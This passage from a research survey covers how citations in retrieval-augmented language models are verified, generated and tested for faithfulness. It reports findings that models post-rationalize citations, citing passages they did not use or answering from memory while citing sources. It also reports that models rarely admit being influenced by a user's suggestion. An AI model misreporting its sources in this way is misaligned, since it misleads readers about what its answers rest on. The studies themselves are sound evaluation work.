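AttrScore's figures are somewhat inflated because Goo and colleagues chose its prompt using the same 208 pairs. On 802 other pairs, its recall was 0.94 and its specificity was 0.48.

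A strict verifier inflates the unsupported rate because most citations are sound, so even a small share of false rejections adds many flags. If *u* is the true share of unsupported citations, then

measured rate = (1 − *u*) × (1 − recall) + *u* × specificity

If 50 of 1,000 citations (5%) are unsupported, a lenient verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of the sound citations and catches half of the unsupported ones would flag 19 + 25 = 44, or 4.4%. A strict verifier that wrongly rejects 14% of the sound citations and catches every unsupported one would flag 133 + 50 = 183, or 18.3%, and almost three quarters of those flags would be false alarms.

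The recall figures in the table can't apply directly to the literature systems. A verifier that accepted only 25% of supported claims would flag at least 75% of all citations, but DeBERTa-NLI flagged less than a fifth. Those systems' claims were presumably easier to match with their sources than SciFact's. The table is still useful for ranking the verifiers, but their error rates depend on the text being checked.

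Even if verifiers flagged citations at the same rate, they could flag different ones. Goo and colleagues compared three of the verifiers on 300 citations. Their percentages work out to 13 flags for AttrScore, 20 for GPT-4o and 53 for DeBERTa-NLI. To measure agreement on flags, they doubled the number of citations that both verifiers flagged and divided it by the two verifiers' combined number of flags. Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.30 across the pairs, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for which citations were supported.

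The low agreement between AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI mostly reflects a difference in strictness. DeBERTa-NLI flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, and with so few flags from AttrScore, agreement couldn't have exceeded 0.39. The low agreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o is more troubling, because they flagged similar numbers of citations but had only five in common, where 13 were possible. These figures are imprecise because there were so few flags, and the 95% interval for AttrScore and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50. Even at 0.50, a reader would see quite different warnings depending on which verifier the developer had picked. Goo and colleagues address this by using human labels to set a flagging threshold that bounds the share of unsupported citations that go unflagged.

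### Moving a verifier to a new kind of text

AttributionBench showed early on that a verifier's accuracy depends on the material it checks. Li and colleagues combined seven datasets with human labels, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A GPT-3.5 model trained on some of this data scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on the two kinds of claim. GPT-4 without such training scored 82 on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but only 59 on ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions.

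Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model had missed a detail or drawn a bad inference. For example, it accepted the claim that a man had become a traitor to his party because the source described a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". Another 27% arose because the annotators could read the whole web page, while the model got only an extract. The evidence in the dataset therefore could not justify some of the human labels. A few other labels were wrong.

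Those models are now old, but researchers still use the datasets. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tests eight automatic scorers on four of these datasets and on HAGRID, another set of long answers. It reports AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows three of the scorers. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning, without testing for entailment, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

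| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but barely beat chance on LFQA. Doubling its maximum input length didn't help. Long answers alone can't explain the failure, because the model had the top score on HAGRID. Long evidence could be a cause, since LFQA's passages run to about 320 words and HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations. Another entailment model, trained on different data, reached 0.72 on LFQA, which suggests that the weakness is partly specific to the first model.

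Ding and colleagues tested whether the scorer with the best average on three of the AttributionBench datasets would also do well on the fourth. It did not, falling short of the best scorer for that dataset by 0.17 on average. When AttributedQA was the fourth, for example, this method led them to choose BERTScore, which scored 0.69, over the entailment model, which scored 0.90. Using MiniCheck for every dataset fell only 0.04 short on average, so it is a reasonable default for someone with no labels.

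Claude Opus 4.8, a strong judge model, was steadier. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and 15% of its responses contained no usable score. Adding a second judge doesn't remove the need for human labels. On 160 claims, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. The models may make the same mistakes, but given what Li and colleagues found about these datasets, some of the human labels are probably wrong.

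Ding and colleagues tested scorers on individual claims and didn't examine whether a poor scorer would change the ranking of whole systems. It may not always, since ALCE ranked its three systems in the same order as human workers did. A mediocre verifier may be good enough for comparing systems if it scores all of them. Measuring an absolute rate or flagging a particular sentence requires a more accurate verifier.

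Human labels also make it possible to correct a rate. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

*u* = (measured rate − (1 − recall)) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

For the lenient verifier in the example of 1,000 citations, the corrected rate is (0.044 − 0.02) ÷ 0.48, or 5%. For the strict one, it is (0.183 − 0.14) ÷ 0.86, which is also 5%, even though the uncorrected rates differed by a factor of four. But the labels used to measure a verifier's errors have to come from the same kind of text as the citations it checks. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 17.7% of the 300 citations, and correcting that figure with its recall and specificity on SciFact gives a negative rate, which is impossible.

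A statement that "5% of citations are unsupported" means little without the name of the verifier, its prompt or threshold, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample of the same system's answers. Two published rates are comparable only if they come from the same verifier and procedure, or if each comes with the human labels needed to correct for the verifier's errors.

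## Adding citations while the answer is written or afterwards

A verifier checks a claim against a source that a system has already chosen. The system can choose that source before the model writes a sentence, right after the sentence, or once the whole answer is finished. The source can shape the sentence only if the system chooses it beforehand, because afterwards the system can only match a source to what the model has already written.

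### Markers beside numbered passages

The simplest method needs only a prompt. The system numbers the retrieved passages, adds them to the model's input and tells the model to put a passage's number after each sentence that relies on it. If passage 1 is the encyclopedia entry on George Harrison and passage 2 is Hurwitz's article, the model should put a 2 after the sentence about Bombay. A program then turns the numbers into links.

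OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends citing blocks of text by default, such as one paragraph of a contract. Citing a whole document is easy for the model but leaves the reader to search it. Citing a range of lines is precise, but models make more mistakes with it. Each block gets a fixed ID, and the prompt defines the exact form of the citation marker, where it goes and what to do when no source supports a claim. The guide also advises developers to use the marker characters that OpenAI's models were trained on, because unfamiliar formats cause more errors, especially on hard tasks.

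The guide includes a program that extracts the markers. It checks the form of each ID but not whether the ID exists. If the sources are "file0" and "file1" and the model cites "file7", the program will accept the marker, so the developer still has to look up each ID.

Small models are bad at this task without special training. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) reports results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Its main score is citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. With one worked example in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7 out of 100 and the much larger GPT-4o scored 65.6.

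This method counts as citing during writing, but the model still writes each sentence before its citation marker. The passages in the input can influence the sentence, but the marker can influence only later text.

### Choosing quotations first

Quote-first methods reverse that order. *Attribute First, then Generate*, a 2024 paper by Slobodkin and colleagues, has the model select passages from the sources, plan which ones each sentence will use, and write the sentences one at a time. For the Harrison answer, the model might select "His debut solo album was 'Wonderwall Music', released in November 1968" and write its sentence from that. The selected passage becomes the sentence's citation, which gives the reader a short quotation to check.

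*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) argues for choosing quotations before writing the answer, because finding them afterwards requires searching through combinations of source sentences. A claim may need two or three sentences together to support it, and 100 sentences can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to test for every claim.

Choosing source text before writing does not guarantee better citations. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran Slobodkin and colleagues' method on Llama3-8B. Its average citation F1 on the ALCE benchmark was 23.6, compared with 35.3 for an ordinary prompt with numbered passages. A small model may struggle to select, plan and write in separate steps. A simpler method, which gave the model key snippets instead of whole passages, reached 48.5. But its average correctness score was 11.6, compared with 22.1 for the ordinary prompt,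 perhaps because the snippets left out facts the answers needed.

A model can change a word by mistake when it copies a quotation. ReClaim, a 2024 method by Xia and colleagues, prevents this. The model alternates between quoting a source and writing a claim based on the quotation. While it quotes, the system allows only words that continue a sentence in the sources. For example, if the only matching sentence in an encyclopedia passage contains "released in November 1968", the model has to write "1968" after "released in November", even if it gives "1969" a higher probability. The quotation therefore always matches the source, but the claim that follows is unrestricted and can still misreport it.

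### Matching sources to a finished answer

A system can also add citations after the model has finished its answer. It splits the answer into claims, searches for passages that might support each one, scores the passages, and cites the best one if its score is high enough. This works on text from any model, including one that answered without retrieving sources.

The scoring can be as simple as a rule Qian and colleagues tested, which adds a citation whenever the similarity between a sentence and a document exceeds a threshold. Similarity is a poor substitute for support, since a false sentence like "Wonderwall Music came out in 1975" closely resembles the passage that contradicts it. More careful systems use a verifier to make the final choice.

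Matching also tends to miss claims that need several sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* found low citation precision and coverage for Gemini and for GPT-4 combined with a Google citation service. Most of the sentences without adequate support had no citation, probably because these systems looked for a single source that proved the whole sentence, and Gemini gave at most one citation per sentence. Such a system would leave the comparison of Liuzhou's and Liaoyang's populations uncited, even with both figures available.

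### Which order works better

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets. Besides ALCE and LongBench-Cite, they used REASONS, which contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER, which contains short factual claims. Each dataset suited one approach, so they adapted it to the other. With ALCE, for example, they had a model draft answers without citations and then add them. All but one of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B.

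They define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against a reference list of citations, and coverage as the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. The fairest comparison is between the two basic versions with retrieval:

| Dataset | Correctness, during writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, during writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
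| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets, but citing during writing gave higher correctness on three of them, though only barely on REASONS. The paper's main findings come from two more elaborate methods and favor citing afterwards more strongly. On ALCE, the elaborate method that cites afterwards reached 42% correctness and 75% coverage, compared with 21% and 37% for the one that cites during writing. On FEVER, the method that cites afterwards had lower correctness (77% compared with 94%) but much higher coverage (74% compared with 27%). The two methods differ in much more than timing, because one adds step-by-step reasoning while the other retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation.

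Two librarians experienced in checking AI citations also rated the outputs. On average across all methods and datasets, they found support for every claim in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. They found invented citations or citations to sources outside the collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes fields, where readers need many sources, and citing during writing for strict checks of single claims. The figures support this advice only weakly. Coverage is hard to interpret because the paper defines it almost the same way as recall, yet reports 28% recall and 62% coverage on ALCE for the basic method that cites afterwards.

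They also conclude that retrieval improves citations more than anything else, whether a system adds citations while writing or afterwards. Most of their results support this, but on ALCE the correctness score for citing afterwards fell from 88% without retrieval to 34% with it. The 88% score without retrieval suggests that something about the adapted dataset made the task unusually easy.

Better evidence about retrieval comes from *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a small research agent that writes briefs about scientific papers. It splits the share of relevant papers that the agent cites into two factors:

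share of relevant papers cited = share that the search finds × share of those found that the agent cites

The search found 43% of the relevant papers, and the agent cited 91 to 93% of those, or about 40% of all the relevant papers. Citing every relevant paper it found would have raised that only to 43%.

The same paper shows that a second pass can reduce coverage. In a separate test on 63 tasks, re-citing weak claims after the agent had written its brief raised citation precision from 0.70 to 0.77 but lowered recall from 0.39 to 0.28.

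Qian and colleagues found that whether it is better to add citations during or after writing depends on how well the model cites. They removed the citations from finished answers and added new ones with their similarity rule. This helped only when the model was bad at citing. When the model cited well, the new citations had lower recall and precision than the originals. A stronger matching method might have done better, but the result gives developers a reason to train models to cite.

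### Training models to cite

Early systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which searched the web, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), which backed its answers with quotations, learned from human examples or judgments. Collecting these takes a long time, especially when someone has to read a long document to find the right sentence.

Later projects had large models write the examples. For LongCite, Zhang and colleagues used the commercial model GLM-4 to find relevant passages and pick the sentences to cite, producing about 45,000 training examples. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on them scored 72.0 on LongBench-Cite, compared with 19.7 for the prompted model.

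Using a reward to score each of a model's outputs teaches it which of its own citations are bad, which imitating good examples does not. Yu and colleagues describe two such methods from 2024. One scores citations in detail and keeps only the best answers as training data. The other, called FRONT, trains the model to prefer a good answer from GPT over a worse one from a weaker model.

A verifier can provide the scores used to select training data, but a different one should grade the results. Qian and colleagues trained a model to correct citations, and at first used the same entailment model to select the training data and to grade the trained model's results. The improvement remained when they graded the results again with GPT-3.5.

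### SelfCite: rewarding citations that change the answer

SelfCite uses the model's own probabilities to test whether a citation matters, so its reward needs no verifier or human labels. If the cited sentences are necessary, removing them should make the model much less likely to write the same statement. If they are sufficient, the statement should remain likely when they are the only source text left.

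Let *r* be the statement, *C* all the source text and *E* the cited sentences. The two tests are

probability drop = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

probability hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)

The reward is their sum. The term log p(*r* | *C*) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The question and the earlier part of the answer stay in the input throughout.

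Suppose the source text has two sentences, one with the dates of Harrison's birth and death and one about the album, and the model has written "It came out in November 1968." Suppose also that the probability of this statement is 0.50 with both sentences, 0.45 with only the album sentence, 0.03 with only the life dates and 0.02 with neither. Using natural logarithms, the rewards are:

| Cited text | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without the cited text | Reward |
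|---|---|---|---|
| Album sentence | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.71 |
| Life dates | 0.03 | 0.45 | −2.71 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.22 |

The reward is correctly much higher for citing the album sentence than for citing the life dates. But it is highest for citing everything, even though the life dates add nothing for a reader. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude any citation longer than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), unless it is a single sentence.

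The reward is also weaker for facts that the model already knows. If the model remembered the release date and gave the statement a probability of 0.40 without the album sentence, citing that sentence would earn only 0.12. The reward is similarly weakened when two sources contain the same fact, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. The reward measures how much the model depends on the text, so it is closer to a measure of citation faithfulness than of correctness.

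Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways, both starting from LongCite's 8B model. In the first, the model writes its answer, then produces ten possible citations for each statement, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward without changing the answer's wording. In one example, the correct citation for a statement summarizing a government report was sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model originally cited 303, 305 and 306, which had a reward of 0.547. The correct set had a reward of 0.578, so it replaced the original.

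Generating ten candidates each time is slow, so the second use is to train the model to cite better at the first attempt. Chuang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 document-question pairs to prefer the answers with improved citations over its original ones. The improved citations were slightly longer, so the model could have learned just to cite more text. To prevent this, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the original answers until the lengths matched. Training with this step raised F1 on one dataset from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered F1 to 60.5 and lengthened citations to 153 tokens on average.

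Averaged over the five datasets in LongBench-Cite, choosing among ten candidates raised F1 from 73.8 to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o, which did not compute the reward, judged the citations. The total gain of 5.3 points is small compared with the gain from LongCite's training examples. Without those examples, Chuang and colleagues reached an F1 of 71.5 by training on citations from ContextCite, another method based on removing source text, and then applying SelfCite. Training with the SelfCite reward left the correctness of the answers almost unchanged, at 69.8 compared with 69.6.

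### C²-Cite: giving the marker a meaning

C²-Cite changes how the model represents a citation marker. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. The embedding of a marker such as "[2]" normally contains no information about the second document, and Yu and colleagues think this leads models to cite wrong or nonexistent documents. C²-Cite replaces the marker's embedding with the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in that document.

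At each step of writing, a small classifier determines whether ordinary text or a citation comes next. If a citation comes next, the system compares the model's current internal state with the averaged embedding of each document and converts the similarities into probabilities, so the model can cite only documents it has. Training also increases the model's attention to a citation marker when it writes the words that follow, so that the cited document influences them.

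On ALCE, the best version had an average citation F1 of 53.2, compared with 50.3 for FRONT, the strongest earlier method in the test. Its average correctness score was 24.3, compared with 20.7 for FRONT. The gains of 5.8% and 17.4% that the paper reports are relative. The gain in citation F1 was larger over ordinary training on the same examples, which scored only 32.8. When Yu and colleagues put back the ordinary marker embeddings, F1 on one dataset fell from 75.3 to 48.8, so the change to the markers seems to account for much of the gain.

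Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on answers with citations answered less accurately than one trained on the same answers without them. They suggest that citation markers disrupt the patterns a model learned from ordinary text. In Chuang and colleagues' figures, however, LongCite's 8B model scored 69.6 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for a version trained without citations. The effect may depend on the training data, so developers need to measure the accuracy of the answers as well as the quality of the citations.

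### Citations in commercial interfaces

Developers who build on a commercial model can often use its built-in citations. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature the company launched in January 2025, describes how Claude cites documents that a developer supplies. The system splits PDFs and plain text into sentences, or uses blocks the developer has prepared. Claude writes its answer with pointers to those sentences or blocks. A program converts each pointer into a location, such as a page or a range of characters, and returns the text found there. Claude can't misquote this text because the program extracts it.

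Other interfaces don't return the passage that supports a citation, so readers have to find it on the page. When Gemini uses Google Search, each citation links part of the answer to a web address. Google's sample code prints a line labelled "Cited text", but this text comes from the answer itself. OpenAI's web search returns the address, the page title and a position in the answer.

| Interface | What a citation returns |
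|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | The exact source text and its location |
| Google, web search | The address and title of the page |
| OpenAI, web search | The address and title of the page |

Some companies also let developers choose when the model cites. Cohere's *RAG Citations* offers "fast" and "accurate" modes for answers that appear as the model writes them. In the accurate mode, the model finishes the answer before linking parts of it to sources. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a separate service that takes a finished answer and a set of facts, and can score how well the facts support each claim, from 0 to 1.

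There are few independent comparisons of these interfaces. Anthropic (2025) reported that its feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom systems in its own tests, and quoted a customer, the financial company Endex, whose rate of invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to zero. Chuang and colleagues tested the feature on LongBench-Cite soon after its launch, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 81.3, about two points above SelfCite, but the lead came entirely from one dataset, DuReader. On the other four, SelfCite's average was slightly higher (78.8 against 78.3). Chuang and colleagues had to split the Chinese documents themselves, because the feature hadn't divided them properly and was citing passages of about 800 tokens.

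### What a valid pointer establishes

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents." This rules out some serious errors that can occur when a model writes a reference from memory, such as citing a document that doesn't exist, citing a passage that isn't in the document, or misquoting it.

A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. A model could cite the encyclopedia's sentence about the release date for the claim about Bombay, with a valid pointer and an exact quotation. The pointer also doesn't show that the source is right or that the model used it. In the feature that Anthropic's *Search results* describes, each citation includes the title and source that the developer provided, so any mistake the developer makes in the title will appear in the citation.

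A guarantee about the pointers in an answer also doesn't mean that every claim has a pointer. In its instructions for extracting cited values from a document, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has a value and a citation, because the interface guarantees neither.

Chuang and colleagues' test shows that a citation can point to real text that doesn't fully support the statement. On DuReader, Claude's citations had a precision of 99.7 and a recall of 88.5. On LongBench-Chat, a set of varied real-world requests, precision was 81.7 and recall was 61.2. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the citations, but many statements still lacked full support.

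## Whether the model used the source it cites

A verifier can show that a passage supports a claim, but not that the model used the passage. Readers can't distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one, which the model added to support an answer it hadn't drawn from the source. Researchers try to tell them apart by changing the passages and checking whether the answer or the citation changes.

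### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The system retrieved the cited document.
2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally influenced the claim.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document identifies Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document, a citation to that document is faithful. If the model produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, the same citation is correct but post-rationalized. A citation to the nightlife document, chosen because it contains the word "Berlin", is post-rationalized and incorrect.

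The text of an answer doesn't show whether a cited document influenced it, so Wallat and colleagues test for effects that such influence would have. If a model relies on a document, altering the relevant facts in it should change the claim or make the model use other evidence. Adding irrelevant text to other documents should not change the citation.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affected Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages and marked the exact words that each citation covered, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor Penguin". The researchers added the phrase to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, then asked the question again. Because such a phrase isn't a claim by itself, they took a citation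 of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These shares leave out answers in which the original statement didn't reappear. It reappeared in 63 to 70% of cases.

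### A control without planting

The raw rates don't show how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control in which the model gets the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate leaves the effect of the planted words. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

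In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

When researchers planted words in retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited, the model followed the planted words in 9.1 to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% on a set that uses other web pages. The control rate is zero by design because, without the planted words, the input is identical to the original, and the model, which always picked the most probable next token, repeats its original answer.

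The control made the biggest difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the planted passage anywhere in the answer, they got rates of 79 to 90%. But the control rate was 100%, so the high rates were an artefact of selecting passages that were already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rates were 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the planted phrase, so the artefact doesn't obviously explain their 55%.

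The 57% for Command R+ and the 14% for Qwen aren't directly comparable, even though both figures concern relevant but uncited passages and are based on questions from Natural Questions.

- **Model.** Command R+ is about 15 times as large as the Qwen model and had special training in citing. It could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. Qwen had to choose one.
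- **Choice of words.** Wallat and colleagues planted the phrase that Command R+ had marked. Qwen doesn't mark phrases, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most letters, which often form a fragment.
- **Cases counted.** Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. They object to the filter because the four words came back in 60 to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing.

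The filter can't account for the whole gap, because even if Command R+ never cited the altered passage in the excluded answers, its rate over all cases would still be 36 to 40%. The rest of the gap could come from the model, the planted words or the rules for citing.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training, which mainly rewarded final answers that matched a reference, did not detectably improve the agents' citations. Two of the agents followed the plant about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, did so slightly more often on every dataset, but the difference was statistically significant only on the web pages (5.9% against 2.9%). The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave the agents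 fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it doesn't show how they cite in normal use.

### What a moved citation shows

Writing an answer and choosing a citation are separate steps, and planting may disturb only the choice of citation. In the Joker case, the model could have taken the actor's name from the Ledger passage and then picked the wrong citation number. If so, its original citation would have met all three conditions for faithfulness. The table shows what planting should do in four situations, assuming the original citation points to a passage that supports the claim.

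| Source of the answer | How the model chooses a citation | Was the original citation faithful? | Does planting move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passage | By content | Yes | No |
| Cited passage | By matching words | Yes | Often |
| Memory | By content | No | No |
| Memory | By matching words | No | Often |

The planting test detects word matching regardless of where the answer came from, so a model that always answered from memory but chose its citations carefully would get a perfect score. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes adding irrelevant text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that they didn't examine the model's internal states to confirm this.

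*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) offers further evidence that models are poor at telling passages apart. It found that models cite the right passage more often when it is in English, and that the passage's position in the input also matters. Neither should affect a model that tracks which passage its information came from. Khan and Bhuyan always planted words at the end of a passage, so position may have influenced their results too. They also suggest that a model citing the altered passage may be following instructions, since the prompt told it to answer from the passages and the one it cites does contain the planted words. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

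A more direct test is to change the facts in the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. If the model then gives the false number, it used the passages, whereas repeating the original means it relied on memory. For example, after they changed a date about the Seljuk Empire to 1866, a model still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages.

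Among answers that gave either number, the share that gave the number from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest tested, with 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger models cited sources for 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. A model that reads an absurd date and rejects it has not ignored the passage. Conversely, a model that follows a false date might still have used its memory when the passage and its memory agreed.

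Even so, the results suggest that a moved citation is weak evidence that a model answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. When the larger models followed the passages, 86 to 99.5% of their cited claims pointed to a passage containing the number. They could usually tell passages apart when only some contained the answer, but planting makes this harder because it puts the same words in two places. Abbas and colleagues didn't test Command R+, so its 57% could still reflect a heavier reliance on memory.

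Checking whether a cited passage supports an answer doesn't show where the answer came from. Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models, and none could reliably tell whether a claim came from the answering model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with the answer it remembers. That explains ordinary use well, but not this test, because every passage with the original number had been changed. The entailment models should have detected that the cited passage gave a different date, but they didn't.

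### ContextCite: deleting parts of the context

Another way to find out what influenced an answer is to delete parts of the input. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many random combinations of sentences and estimate each sentence's influence from the results. SelfCite's reward, by contrast, comes from testing one proposed citation. ContextCite works in four steps:

1. Split the source text into sentences and delete a random selection, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
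2. Compute the probability that the model would write the same statement from what remains, without generating a new answer.
3. Repeat with other random selections, and convert each probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight is its score.

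Take the statement that *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968, and a source with one sentence about the album and one giving Harrison's life dates. With the same invented probabilities as in the SelfCite example, the data are:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Album only | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Life dates only | 0.03 | −3.48 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 |

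The best-fitting linear model is

log-odds ≈ −3.84 + 3.58 × album + 0.31 × life dates

where each variable is 1 if the sentence remains and 0 if it doesn't. The album sentence gets almost all the credit. ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a method that penalizes large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero, so it might drop the life dates altogether.

Two sentences give only four combinations, but a long document has far too many to try. With LASSO, a small sample is enough because a statement usually depends on just a few sentences. In one of the paper's examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for a simpler method, deleting one source at a time, partly by using a smaller model to rule out most sources first.

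Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell. They also tested whether the scores could predict the effect of new random deletions. ContextCite consistently did better than methods based on the model's attention or on how close each source sentence is in meaning to the statement. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

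ContextCite is less useful for telling whether an answer came from memory. When Abbas and colleagues ran it on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it separated claims from memory and claims from the passages no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.507. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had expected it to give no source much credit when an answer came from memory. As with SelfCite's reward, deleting a passage may have little effect if the same fact is in another passage or in the model's memory. The best of the ten methods Abbas and colleagues compared measures how much the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, but on the main set of questions, no more than 45% of its flags were right for any model.

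Asking the model what it used is no more reliable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading commercial and open models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to name anything they had relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but rarely did so in four attempts without it. The models' accuracy in reporting whether a suggestion had influenced them, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. Most models rarely reported being influenced.

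Training models to report what they had relied on made those reports more accurate, while rewarding correct answers did not. Zhou and colleagues took four open models' own responses, corrected only the final line about what the model had relied on, and trained the models on the corrected responses. Accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training data also included retrieved passages, so a similar method might make citations more faithful.

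### How Llama decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) changed values inside the model instead of changing the passages. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The model had to answer the question and cite the document only if the document supported the answer.

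They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. The effect of a patch is

score = (patched preference − irrelevant preference) ÷ (relevant preference − irrelevant preference)

A score of 1 means that copying one part of the relevant run into the irrelevant run fully restores the tendency to cite, and a score of 0 means that the copying has no effect.

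The process seems to start with matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes the result to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then add to the signal, and later layers turn it into a decision. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single component could produce a citation by itself.

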